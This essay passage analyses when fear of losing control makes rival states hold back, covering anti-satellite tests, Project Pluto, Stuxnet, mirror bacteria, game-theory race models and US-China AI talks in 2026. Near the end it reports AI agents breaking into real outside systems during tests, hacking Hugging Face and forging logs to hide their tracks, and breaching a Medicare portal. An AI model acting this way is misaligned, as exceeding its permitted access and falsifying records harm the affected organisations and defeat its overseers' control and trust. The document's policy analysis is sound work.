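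The Chinese and Russian armed forces may have acted with little advice from the civilian officials who would have to deal with the debris. If so, these tests resemble the Soviet germ programme, in which nobody who knew enough to object was responsible for doing so. Or both governments may have understood the danger and thought it worth accepting to show their rivals what they could do. In either case, states do not always act on the shared interest that Moltz identifies.

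In April 2022, five months after the Russian test, the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of missiles launched directly at satellites. That December, 155 countries voted for a United Nations resolution calling on others to make the same promise. China and Russia voted against it, and India abstained.

The United States gave up little by making this promise. It had already shown that it could hit a satellite, it kept the interceptors, and its forces rely heavily on satellites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) argues that a ban on debris-creating tests would benefit every state active in space. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* (2026) notes that the United States has not destroyed a satellite with a missile since 2008 but has never written this restraint into law.

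The moratorium also leaves room for an arms race, because a weapon can disable a satellite without shattering it. In September 2026 the United States acknowledged that it was operating weapons in orbit (CNA, *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race*, 2026). In December a US military official confirmed that China had tested a weapon in space (CBS News, *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon*, 2026). The same week, *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites* (Gohd, 2026) described Russia's break with a 50-year-old agreement on registering launches. Fear of debris gives states a reason to avoid weapons whose debris would wreck their own satellites, but not to keep weapons out of space.

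### A missile that was too dangerous to test

In 1957 the US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission began Project Pluto to build a cruise missile powered by a nuclear reactor. The reactor would heat incoming air and blast it out of the back, so the missile could fly enormous distances without ordinary fuel. It would fly low at about three times the speed of sound and drop hydrogen bombs on one Soviet target after another. Thick shielding would have made the missile too heavy to fly, so the reactor would have irradiated the ground below, including any allied countries on the way, and released radioactive particles in the exhaust.

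In May 1964 a full-size version of the engine ran successfully for about five minutes in the Nevada desert, at roughly 500 megawatts. But nobody found an acceptable way to fly it. A missile that strayed off course would not soon run out of fuel. Proposals included flying it on a tether in Nevada, or flying it in figures of eight over the Pacific near Wake Island and then sinking it in deep water with its radioactive reactor. The Pentagon cancelled the project on 1 July 1964, after spending about $260 million.

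The difficulty of testing Pluto was a real control problem, and the government was protecting its own citizens and allies from its own weapon. That alone probably would not have ended the project. By 1964 the United States had ballistic missiles that could reach the Soviet Union in half an hour, and no defence could reliably stop them. Some officials also thought Pluto was provocative and worried that Moscow would copy it. As with biological weapons, the government could act on the danger more easily once the military had another way to do the same job.

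Russia later judged a similar idea differently. In March 2018 President Putin announced the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and presented it as a way round American missile defences. In August 2019 an explosion at a test site on the White Sea killed five nuclear specialists. American officials concluded that it happened while a crew was recovering one of the missiles from the sea. The programme continued, and in October 2025 General Valery Gerasimov told Putin that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours.

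The Russian engine may release less radiation than Pluto's would have, but its design is secret. Many outside experts doubt that Russia needs the missile, because its ballistic missiles could already overwhelm American defences. But Russian leaders evidently wanted to guard against better defences in future, and they accepted a risk that the Pentagon had been glad to avoid. American restraint did not stop Russia from pursuing this weapon half a century later.

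### Code that spreads by itself

A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine without further instructions, so its makers give up some control as soon as they release it. They can still limit the damage it does as it spreads.

Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet worm in June 2010, after it had sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it. The worm infected about 100,000 computers, mostly in Iran, but did little harm to nearly all of them because it attacked only equipment that matched the set-up at Natanz. Its makers also limited how many machines it could infect from a single USB stick and set it to stop spreading in June 2012.

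The limits built into Stuxnet look like an effort to avoid unintended damage. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, thought they showed the influence of government lawyers. They also helped to keep the operation secret, since a worm that damages only its target attracts less attention. Stuxnet's makers contained the damage but lost control of the code, which spread far beyond Natanz. Researchers took it apart and published what they found.

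NotPetya had no comparable limits. In June 2017, hackers released it through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The American and British governments identified the hackers as Russian military intelligence officers, but Russia denied responsibility. The malware looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. It reached companies with offices in Ukraine and spread through their networks abroad, disrupting the Danish shipping line Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. It also spread back into Russia and hit the state-controlled oil company Rosneft. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion, far above the limit Stix and colleagues set for classing a loss of control as a mere deviation.

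No treaty on self-spreading malware followed, but there is some evidence that Russia became more careful. Microsoft reported in June 2022 that Russian hackers had confined the destructive software they used during the invasion of Ukraine to particular networks inside the country. They may have wanted to avoid another worm that spread back to Russia, but fear of provoking NATO would have produced the same caution. The caution had limits. On the first day of the invasion, an attack on a satellite internet network used by Ukraine's forces also cut the remote link to thousands of wind turbines in Germany.

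### An organism that nobody has made

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but scientists might be able to within ten to thirty years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026).

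In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to make mirror cells, warned in the journal Science that nobody should try to make them. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might multiply almost unnoticed inside a person, an animal or a plant. Natural predators and most antibiotics might fail to kill it for the same reason. It would need food it could digest, but some common nutrients are identical to their mirror images. These are predictions from biochemistry and from experiments on separate mirror molecules, because no mirror organism exists to test.

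If the prediction is right, mirror life is the purest case of the control motive so far, because the country that made the organism would be as exposed to it as any other. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, warn that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They therefore recommend that the United States commit to not developing mirror life even if it suspects others of doing so, since a rival's uncontrolled organism would be no reason to make another. They also want early talks with China, because an approach limited to allies could start the competition it was meant to prevent.

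They concede that somebody might go ahead anyway. A scientist might reject the warning or feel sure of containing the organism, and a government might think it could control the organism as a weapon. The Soviet work on smallpox makes that last possibility hard to dismiss.

Mirror bacteria seem to offer few benefits to anyone, which makes an agreement not to build them more likely but also makes it weaker evidence of how strong the fear is. The Carnegie Endowment contrasts them with nuclear weapons, which already existed when experts raised the alarm and gave their owners an advantage. It is harder to decide where research should stop, because individual mirror molecules could make useful medicines and some of the same advances would help someone build a whole cell. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) takes its title from the synthetic biologist John Glass, who said that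 pretty much everyone agreed on this, but Ireland adds that prevention is proving harder than one might expect.

Governments have acted mainly by restricting research funding. On 20 July 2026, the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026) barred federal agencies from funding work that makes biological agents more dangerous, including the creation of mirror organisms. Universities that take federal money must also watch for such work when others fund it. Scientists who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Designing organisms purely on a computer is still allowed in most cases. According to the policy, stopping all privately funded work would require further legislation.

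The policy covers much more than mirror life, and much of the criticism is about its other parts. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* (2026) reports the American Society for Microbiology's complaint that the broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. By September 2026 no government had banned mirror life by law, and scientists disagreed about whether one should, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but it cannot impose one.

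### Danger and usefulness

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Center for a New American Security, 2022) reviewed past attempts to limit weapons and concluded that military value matters most to whether states want a limit. The five cases mostly fit this conclusion. Danger to the user helped to stop Pluto when better missiles were available, but it has not stopped Burevestnik. States can also limit a useful weapon if they can remove the uncontrolled part and keep the rest, as navies did by fitting mines with switches that disarmed them. States cannot switch off radiation or debris in orbit, so they have had to give up the explosion itself, or at least the test.

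| Technology | Danger to the user | Form of restraint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting mines | Mines hit the owner's ships and turn neutrals against it | Treaty requiring mines to disarm themselves | Never strictly applied in a war, but influenced customary law |
| Explosions in orbit | Radiation and debris damage the owner's satellites | Treaty against nuclear tests in space; voluntary moratorium on destructive missile tests | States have kept to the nuclear ban; China and Russia rejected the call for a moratorium |
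| Nuclear-powered cruise missile | Radiation along the route; a missile that strays | Cancellation by the United States alone | No American missile flew; Russia developed its own |
| Self-spreading malware | The worm spreads back into the attacker's country | Limits written into the code | Stuxnet did little stray damage; NotPetya, without such limits, did a great deal |
| Mirror bacteria | An infection that nobody could contain | Scientists' warnings and limits on funding | Nobody has made one; no government had banned it by law as of September 2026 |

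## When is fear of losing control enough to make rivals hold back?

A government deciding whether to limit a dangerous technology usually has a rival to consider. It must weigh what it would gain by pressing ahead, what it would lose if the rival did so instead, and how much safer anyone would be if it alone held back. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can express these questions in a few lines of algebra.

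### A model of two states

The model below is only an illustration with invented numbers. Two states choose at the same moment whether to race for a powerful technology or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. A state that wins gains W, and a state that is beaten loses L. If the race ends in loss of control, nobody wins and each state loses C. The chance of this is p₁ if one state races and p₂ if both do. Normally p₂ is higher, because competitors have less time for precautions. When both race without losing control, each wins half the time.

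A state that races alone can therefore expect (1 − p₁)W − p₁C. It has no reason to race against a rival that is holding back unless this is more than zero. Mutual restraint is stable, in the sense that neither state gains by abandoning it alone, when

p₁ ≥ W/(W + C).

If winning is worth 10 and loss of control costs 100, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9 per cent.

The loss from being beaten, L, does not appear in this condition because a state that is sure its rival will hold back need not fear defeat. L matters when the rival races. A state that also races can then expect (1 − p₂)(W − L)/2 − p₂C, and one that holds back can expect −(1 − p₁)L − p₁C. With L also set at 10, the results are as follows.

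| Chance of losing control if one races / both race | Race alone | Hold back while the rival races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 10% | +4.5 | −14.5 | −10 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 15% / 20% | −6.5 | −23.5 | −20 | Do what the rival does |
| 15% / 30% | −6.5 | −23.5 | −30 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

At 5 and 10 per cent the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. At 15 and 20 per cent they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Fear alone is enough to make them hold back only at 15 and 30 per cent.

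The last two cases differ in how much danger a state adds by joining a race that its rival has already started. With these payoffs, joining is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of losing control by more than 8.5 percentage points. A state can therefore be terrified of a technology and still race, if it thinks catastrophe is about as likely whether or not it joins.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes the extreme case, in which whoever moves second faces the same chance of total loss whatever it does. It concludes that greater danger does not deter states from racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual work). In the two-state model, setting p₁ equal to p₂ likewise means that greater danger does not deter a state from joining a race. Greater danger can still deter a state from starting one, because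 a state whose rival is holding back can keep the risk at zero by holding back too. The paper's pessimistic conclusion therefore seems to depend on assuming that somebody will race.

The model fits the earlier cases reasonably well. Nixon's advisers expected to gain almost nothing from germ weapons, and if W is only 1, the threshold falls to about 1 per cent. Governments that kept missiles ready to launch on warning were worried about L. But this is a weak test of the model, because anyone who already knows the outcome can easily choose numbers that fit it.

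### How sure does a state have to be?

In an assurance game each state has to guess what the other will do. At 15 and 20 per cent, holding back is the better choice if a state thinks its rival is at least 35 per cent likely to do the same. That threshold is low enough that it would leave room for quite imperfect inspections.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion about superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They start from two assumptions they attribute to people who want the United States to race to build it. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that states are well informed and put their own survival first.

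Katzke and Futerman argue that if these assumptions are true, the race is self-defeating. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the project before it was finished. A system able to overwhelm the world's armies would threaten its owner's survival if it escaped control. The very rapid progress needed for such an advantage would also leave little time to develop safeguards. Even a system that stayed under control would give a handful of people enough power to end democracy at home. They conclude that states should see the race as a "trust dilemma", also called an assurance game.

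Their illustrative payoffs give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On these figures, a state should hold back if it is only about 11 per cent confident that its rival will too. This explains why they think verification, or checking that each side is keeping an agreement, "could be far from perfect".

The result depends heavily on the small gap between 0 and 1. Katzke and Futerman also assume that a state regards being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case, comparable to human extinction. If L is raised from 10 to 100 to match C in the two-state model, the confidence a state needs at 15 and 20 per cent rises from 35 to 87 per cent.

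Another of their own examples supports the same conclusion. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not, with results that Washington considers just as bad. A state that cares only about its survival would go ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build it. Adding the risks of war and domestic tyranny would make racing less attractive and lower that threshold, but their argument for relaxed verification depends on those risks being large.

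A government could also decide that loss of control is much worse than defeat. If C is 1,000 and L is 100, holding back is slightly better at 15 and 20 per cent, even against a rival that races. Early in the American atomic bomb project, physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote one of them, Arthur Compton, who thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The project continued after calculations showed that such a fire was improbable, so the government never had to show whether it shared Compton's priorities.

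Making defeat less damaging would also help. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a possible US promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. If rivals believed the promise, L would fall and they would need less confidence to hold back. Patell and Guest warn that a penalty for breaking the promise that looks large today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made dominant, and that the leaders who made the promise might change their minds or leave office. They think partial reassurance is more feasible, because rivals are unsure whether such dominance is possible.

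The leader could also share other discoveries with the country that is behind if that country gives up one dangerous technology. *The IAEA Solution* models such a pact.

### When only one side is afraid

Two states can also disagree about the danger. Suppose a worried state puts the chance of losing control at 15 per cent if one state races and 20 per cent if both do, a sceptical state puts it at 5 and 10 per cent, and each knows the other's estimates. The sceptical state races because, on its own estimates, racing is better whatever its rival does. The worried state expects this and races too, since it prefers a payoff of −20 from racing to −23.5 from holding back. It would have held back against a rival that shared its fear. If it instead put the chances at 15 and 30 per cent, it would hold back even against the sceptical state, which would race alone.

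One government's alarm is therefore not enough. The sceptic would hold back without changing its estimates only if the prize shrank from 10 to about 5.3 or the harm from losing control rose from 100 to 190. Two frightened states can also end up racing if each wrongly thinks the other is unconcerned, so restraint depends partly on what Washington and Beijing believe about each other's fears, as well as about AI.

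Differences in capability can have a similar effect. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), each state either races towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to maximise safety, which slows it down. A leader may be willing to pause even while its rival races, because it could still win. The rival may see the pause as its only chance to catch up. In this situation, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", the leader's caution does not lead its rival to hold back.

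Their formulas also show how bad a catastrophe must be for rivals to pause. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with fairly predictable progress, each will pause if the other does once the catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, and will pause whatever the other does once it is about 8.9 times as bad. If progress is twice as uncertain, these figures fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is less likely to decide who wins. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests, though they think the room for one is limited at present.

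*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma instead. In its model, a state's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any state that slows down for safety becomes less secure. But this measure of security contains no term for a disaster, so the model largely assumes that fear of losing control won't make rivals hold back. The paper's reason for the omission is more persuasive: defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while losing control of AI is a prospective one. A government that counted future losses at half their value would treat C as 50 instead of 100. The threshold for mutual restraint would then rise from 9 to nearly 17 per cent, and a state that put the risk at 15 per cent would race.

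### How carefully do racers race?

In some models nobody can drop out, so the competitors decide only how careful to be. The best known is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and it causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. A safe victory is worth 1 and a disaster 0. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards the others, so for bitter enemies (enmity of 1) defeat is as bad as disaster.

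The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each weighs the slightly better chance of winning it gets from cutting safety against the extra risk of disaster if it wins. When random differences in capability are about as large as the advantage from abandoning all safety, two bitter enemies both choose a safety level of one half, which means a 50 per cent chance of disaster. That chance is 80 per cent with five such teams, and zero with two teams whose enmity is one half.

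When teams are bitter enemies, knowing more about capabilities makes disaster more likely. Suppose the differences in capability are twice as large. Two teams that know neither their own capability nor the other's then take full precautions and cause no disaster. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent, because a weak team has reason to cut corners on safety. If each also knows the other's, the chance is 42 per cent, because teams that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. When enmity is lower, publishing every team's capability can be safer than letting teams keep this information private.

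In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add luck to the earlier model, so the highest score improves a state's chances but no longer guarantees victory. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead makes victory very likely. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state may lose the prize by being slightly more cautious. When luck matters more, it becomes safer for capabilities to be public than private, because states that find they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the danger from states that find they are level.

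They illustrate the effect of secrecy with intercontinental missiles. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production without offering proof, and the US Air Force privately estimated that Moscow was far ahead. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example shows how a false belief about a rival can speed up an arms race, but it is weaker support for the model, which is about cutting corners on safety, not the number of missiles a country builds.

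### Can safer technology make a race more dangerous?

Safety research makes a given technology less likely to cause a disaster, but it also makes states more willing to use it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. Each can wait, use a powerful version that it poorly understands, or use a weaker and safer one. A disaster is always worse for them than defeat. Even so, making the powerful version somewhat safer can raise the overall chance of disaster, because states then use it when they would otherwise have waited or used the weaker one.

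The two-state model shows the same effect. When the risks are 15 and 20 per cent, two states that trust each other hold back, and the chance of disaster is zero. If researchers halve both risks, to 7.5 and 10 per cent, racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, so both states race and the chance of disaster rises to 10 per cent. Safety research still immediately benefits states that are already racing, and Stafford and colleagues find that further improvements reduce the danger once a technology is safe enough.

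Stafford and colleagues also find that close races are not always the most dangerous. A state that is far behind may give up, but one that is moderately behind may gamble on a technology it does not understand if it hates its rival and can still win by taking risks. That state may become more careful if it catches up.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches what looks like the opposite result on safety. In its model, two AI companies can each change speed at any time, and disaster becomes possible once the leader gets ahead of a steadily advancing safety threshold. The companies can race or slow down so that safety work can keep up (pacing). If the risk is low, they cannot sustain pacing. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are stable, and at high risk, pacing is still stable but unconditional racing is not.

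Faster progress on safety favours pacing in this model. In one version, a company's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and the hazard is constant above the threshold. If safety advances at half the top speed of AI development, pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.5 and racing is no longer stable above 1. If safety advances at nine-tenths of that speed, the figures fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

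The two results are compatible. In Stafford and colleagues' model, safety research makes reckless behaviour less dangerous and so more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh assume that faster safety progress lets careful companies advance more quickly, so there is less to gain by being reckless. They also find that a lower hazard favours racing. Research that lets states safely move faster should therefore encourage restraint more than research that only makes recklessness less dangerous, though a single discovery may well do both.

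Fudenberg and Koh study companies, though they think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. Their model also suggests that states in a prisoner's dilemma may both keep holding back if they can observe and respond to each other, because each fears that one departure would start a permanent race. This works only if both states prefer mutual restraint to a race and detect cheating soon enough.

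Much of the disagreement between these models comes from what they allow the players to do and how bad they assume a disaster is.

| Model | What players can do | Disaster compared with defeat | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Choose how carefully to race | At least as bad; equal for bitter enemies | More rivals, enmity and information usually add danger |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The same, but luck affects who wins | At least as bad; equal for bitter enemies | Openness is safer than secrecy unless small leads are decisive |
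| Stafford and colleagues | Wait, or use a safer or riskier version | Always worse | Partial safety improvements can increase risk |
| Katzke and Futerman | Race or cooperate | Both are worst cases | States that trust each other hold back |
| Roussel and colleagues | Race or pause | Can be many times worse | Each state may choose a moratorium out of self-interest |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Change speed at any time | Ends all profits, while a company that falls behind keeps some | Pacing is possible once the risk is high enough |

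None of these models shows that fear will restrain real governments. They treat a state as one calculating actor, but the Soviet germ programme survived partly because the people who understood its dangers depended on it for their careers.

### Using the danger as a threat

The risk of disaster has given states a reason to hold back, but a state can also use that risk to put pressure on a rival. Although Schelling worked on preventing accidental war, he also advised leaders to use risk this way, most famously in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he described the "threat that leaves something to chance".

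He argued that a threat to begin a nuclear war on purpose is hard to believe, because the state making it would be destroyed too. A threat to do something that might get out of control is easier to believe. A government can make a mistake more likely by moving forces closer together or raising their alert level, and make clear that the danger will continue until the other side gives way. The two sides then compete over who will tolerate the risk for longer, though neither chooses the catastrophe.

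In the two-state model, no government would deliberately accept a loss of 100 to win a dispute. But it might continue a reckless programme for another month at a 3 per cent risk of that loss to both sides, which is an expected loss of 3 for each. A rival that could end the danger with a concession worth 2 would do better to concede. The threat is more attractive to a government that doubts the danger. If it puts the risk at 1 per cent, it expects to lose only 1, while a rival that puts the risk at 3 per cent still expects to lose 3.

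To reach mutual restraint in an assurance game, a state that fears losing control has to convince its rival that it would rather hold back. But the more convincingly it shows its fear, the easier it becomes to threaten. It may therefore hide that fear, and a rival that was just as worried might then conclude that it has to race.

The tactic works less well for AI in one respect. A government can usually end a military alert when it gets what it wants, and most of the extra risk ends with it. It could also stop training a new AI system, but it might be unable to recall one that had already escaped its control. The threat also works only if the rival believes in the danger. If the rival doesn't, the government takes the risk without gaining any leverage.

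### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspections could give each side the confidence to hold back, but they can also expose information that makes a state less secure. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask why states so often spend heavily on weapons when an agreement could give them much the same security for less. They answer that monitoring has to show whether a state is complying without showing so much that it endangers the state's security. An inspector looking for banned missiles also learns where the permitted ones are. According to a Belfer Center summary of Vaynman's later work, the information used to check compliance might also reveal "other capabilities or targets."

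To add this loss to the two-state model, suppose that a state holding back must admit inspectors and suffers a net loss of i from the secrets it gives away. At 15 and 20 per cent, holding back is worthwhile only if i is no more than 10q − 3.5, where q is the chance that the rival is also holding back. Inspections that leave a state 60 per cent confident of its rival's restraint are therefore worth accepting only if i is no more than 2.5. The limit rises to 5.5 at 90 per cent confidence and 6.5 at complete certainty. If closer inspection increases the loss faster than it increases confidence, there may be no acceptable arrangement, even though both states fear the technology and would prefer restraint.

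The trade-off is more severe for some technologies than for others. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who consider how easily inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply a technology is built into a country's economy and armed forces. With AI in general, the uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is deeply built into both. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be easier to inspect, because it would need enormous data centres that a state could keep apart from its military systems. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to spread the work across many sites or to do it with much less computing power.

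What the inspectors find out also matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues' result implies that showing two bitter rivals they are level could make a decisive race more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh find that openness helps, because a company that can hide its most advanced models for longer can build a larger lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if companies can't hide their models for too long. The difference is that Emery-Xu and colleagues' states are already committed to racing, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can still slow down. Inspectors would help most if they could show that a rival had not started a forbidden project while revealing as little as possible about how quickly it could finish one.

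## What have the United States and China said and done about losing control of AI?

By the autumn of 2026, governments had real examples of AI systems acting against their owners' wishes. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, increasingly worked as agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. The American company Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models had broken into real outside systems during tests meant to be simulations, and Meta and Google confirmed similar episodes. Laurie Chen of Reuters reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) that in July nearly 700 agents built on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide their tracks by forging logs.

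In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October because one of them had gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

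Most of these episodes would probably count only as deviations on Stix and colleagues' scale, since people stopped them and none is known to have caused enormous losses. They also all involved American companies' models, so Beijing could regard them as another country's problem. OpenAI, rather than the US government, ordered the pause.

### A pledge about nuclear launches

The two governments made their clearest joint statement on 16 November 2024, when President Joe Biden met President Xi Jinping in Lima, Peru. The White House announced that the leaders had affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's official summary included the same point. The leaders also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

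The promise required nothing new of the United States, which had made the same commitment with Britain and France two years earlier. It probably required little change from China either, since there is no public sign that Beijing wanted a machine to make the decision. But American officials had been asking China for such a commitment, and Xi had not given one before.

The statement did not define human control or provide any way to check it. It also did not mention AI in warning systems, which may be the more serious gap. Stanislav Petrov judged the Soviet alarm of 1983 false partly because he distrusted the satellites. A president with a few minutes left and a high-confidence assessment from an AI system would still control the decision, but might have little basis for doubting the assessment.

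### China's safety frameworks

Chinese regulators wrote about losing control of AI well before the incidents of 2026. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025 under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China, made preventing loss of control one of its principles and warned of risks that could threaten human survival. These statements express a fear of the technology itself, and they go further than anything the Trump administration had put in an official document on AI safety.

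A new version followed in September 2026. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the new version focuses on autonomous agents and "embodied AI", such as robots, and names "loss of control" as a core risk. About two weeks earlier, the same regulator had publicly warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks".

Both frameworks are non-binding guidance. China's binding rules require AI services for the public to pass a government security review and register before launch, and the rules on generative AI that took effect in 2023 require their output to uphold "core socialist values". Those 2023 rules exempt research that offers no service to the public. Several of the American incidents happened during testing, so a Chinese laboratory might have a similar accident without breaking the 2023 rules. China has regulated chatbots' public output more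 strictly than agents' actions in laboratories, which suggests that its leaders worry more about chatbot output.

### The Beijing summit and the summer of 2026

President Trump visited Xi in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. They agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). They discussed AI only lightly, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, and neither government's account explicitly mentioned their growing competition over technology.

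The summit produced new channels for consultation, but specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how useful they would be. An essay from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more hopeful and credited the meeting with giving AI a more pragmatic place in strategic talks. Neither side accepted any limit on AI. The mood was also poor. Before the trip, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

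In June Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of frontier models for cybersecurity dangers before release. His administration had still not published the criteria by early September. That week, at a meeting of the G20 group of large economies, American officials urged other governments not to write rules specifically for AI. China signed the resulting Carolina Principles at almost the same time as its own regulator was warning of extreme loss of control. Its signature is hard to reconcile with a government preparing to restrain its own companies, though signing a general declaration may have been an easy favour to Washington before the next summit.

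### The call for pacing

The strongest pressure for restraint in 2026 came from inside American companies. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking for the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). They asked for the means to slow down, such as ways for companies to prove what they are doing, but did not say when anyone should use them.

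On the weekend of 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a precautionary slowdown in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He also proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine models, logs and internal messages. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, slowed some of his company's work too. He wrote, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (quoted in ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

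Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment gave two reasons for the timing: researchers were finding that AI helped them build better AI faster and faster, and safety measures kept failing. But he noted that the companies had not agreed on what to slow. They could limit the capabilities of new models, the computing power they used, or the share of resources that went into building new systems instead of running existing ones. Leicht thought the government would also have to remove legal obstacles to cooperation and bind any company that refused to join.

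Trump was not interested. He had told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins," and played down the need to slow development. In the two-state model, he was talking about the benefit of winning and the harm of losing, but not the harm from a disaster that would also hurt the winner. Some observers thought he might even use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

China's foreign ministry dismissed the appeals for pacing as "fearmongering". If it meant that the danger was imaginary, it was contradicting the country's own cyberspace regulator. Scott Singer, Leicht's colleague, attributed the reaction partly to China's fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain its economic development. He thought Beijing might change its position once Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

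Beijing had some reason for suspicion. The proposal came from the leading companies in the United States, which was ahead in AI and restricted the sale of advanced chips to China. Amodei himself warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". Such a slowdown could look like a way to preserve the American lead. A blog linked to Chinese state media had already insisted that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to both countries' models.

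### A dialogue and an incident channel

The two governments held their first official talks on AI of Trump's second term in September, a few days before Xi arrived in Washington. The talks were part of a round of trade negotiations, as China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also handled trade with China, led the American side.

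Laurie Chen's sources had described the American agenda in advance. The United States wanted to monitor cyberattacks directed by AI, and suggested asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information. It worried that a Chinese company would soon build a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. It also planned to complain that Chinese firms were copying American models through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. Apart from rogue agents, these concerns are about what a rival might do deliberately.

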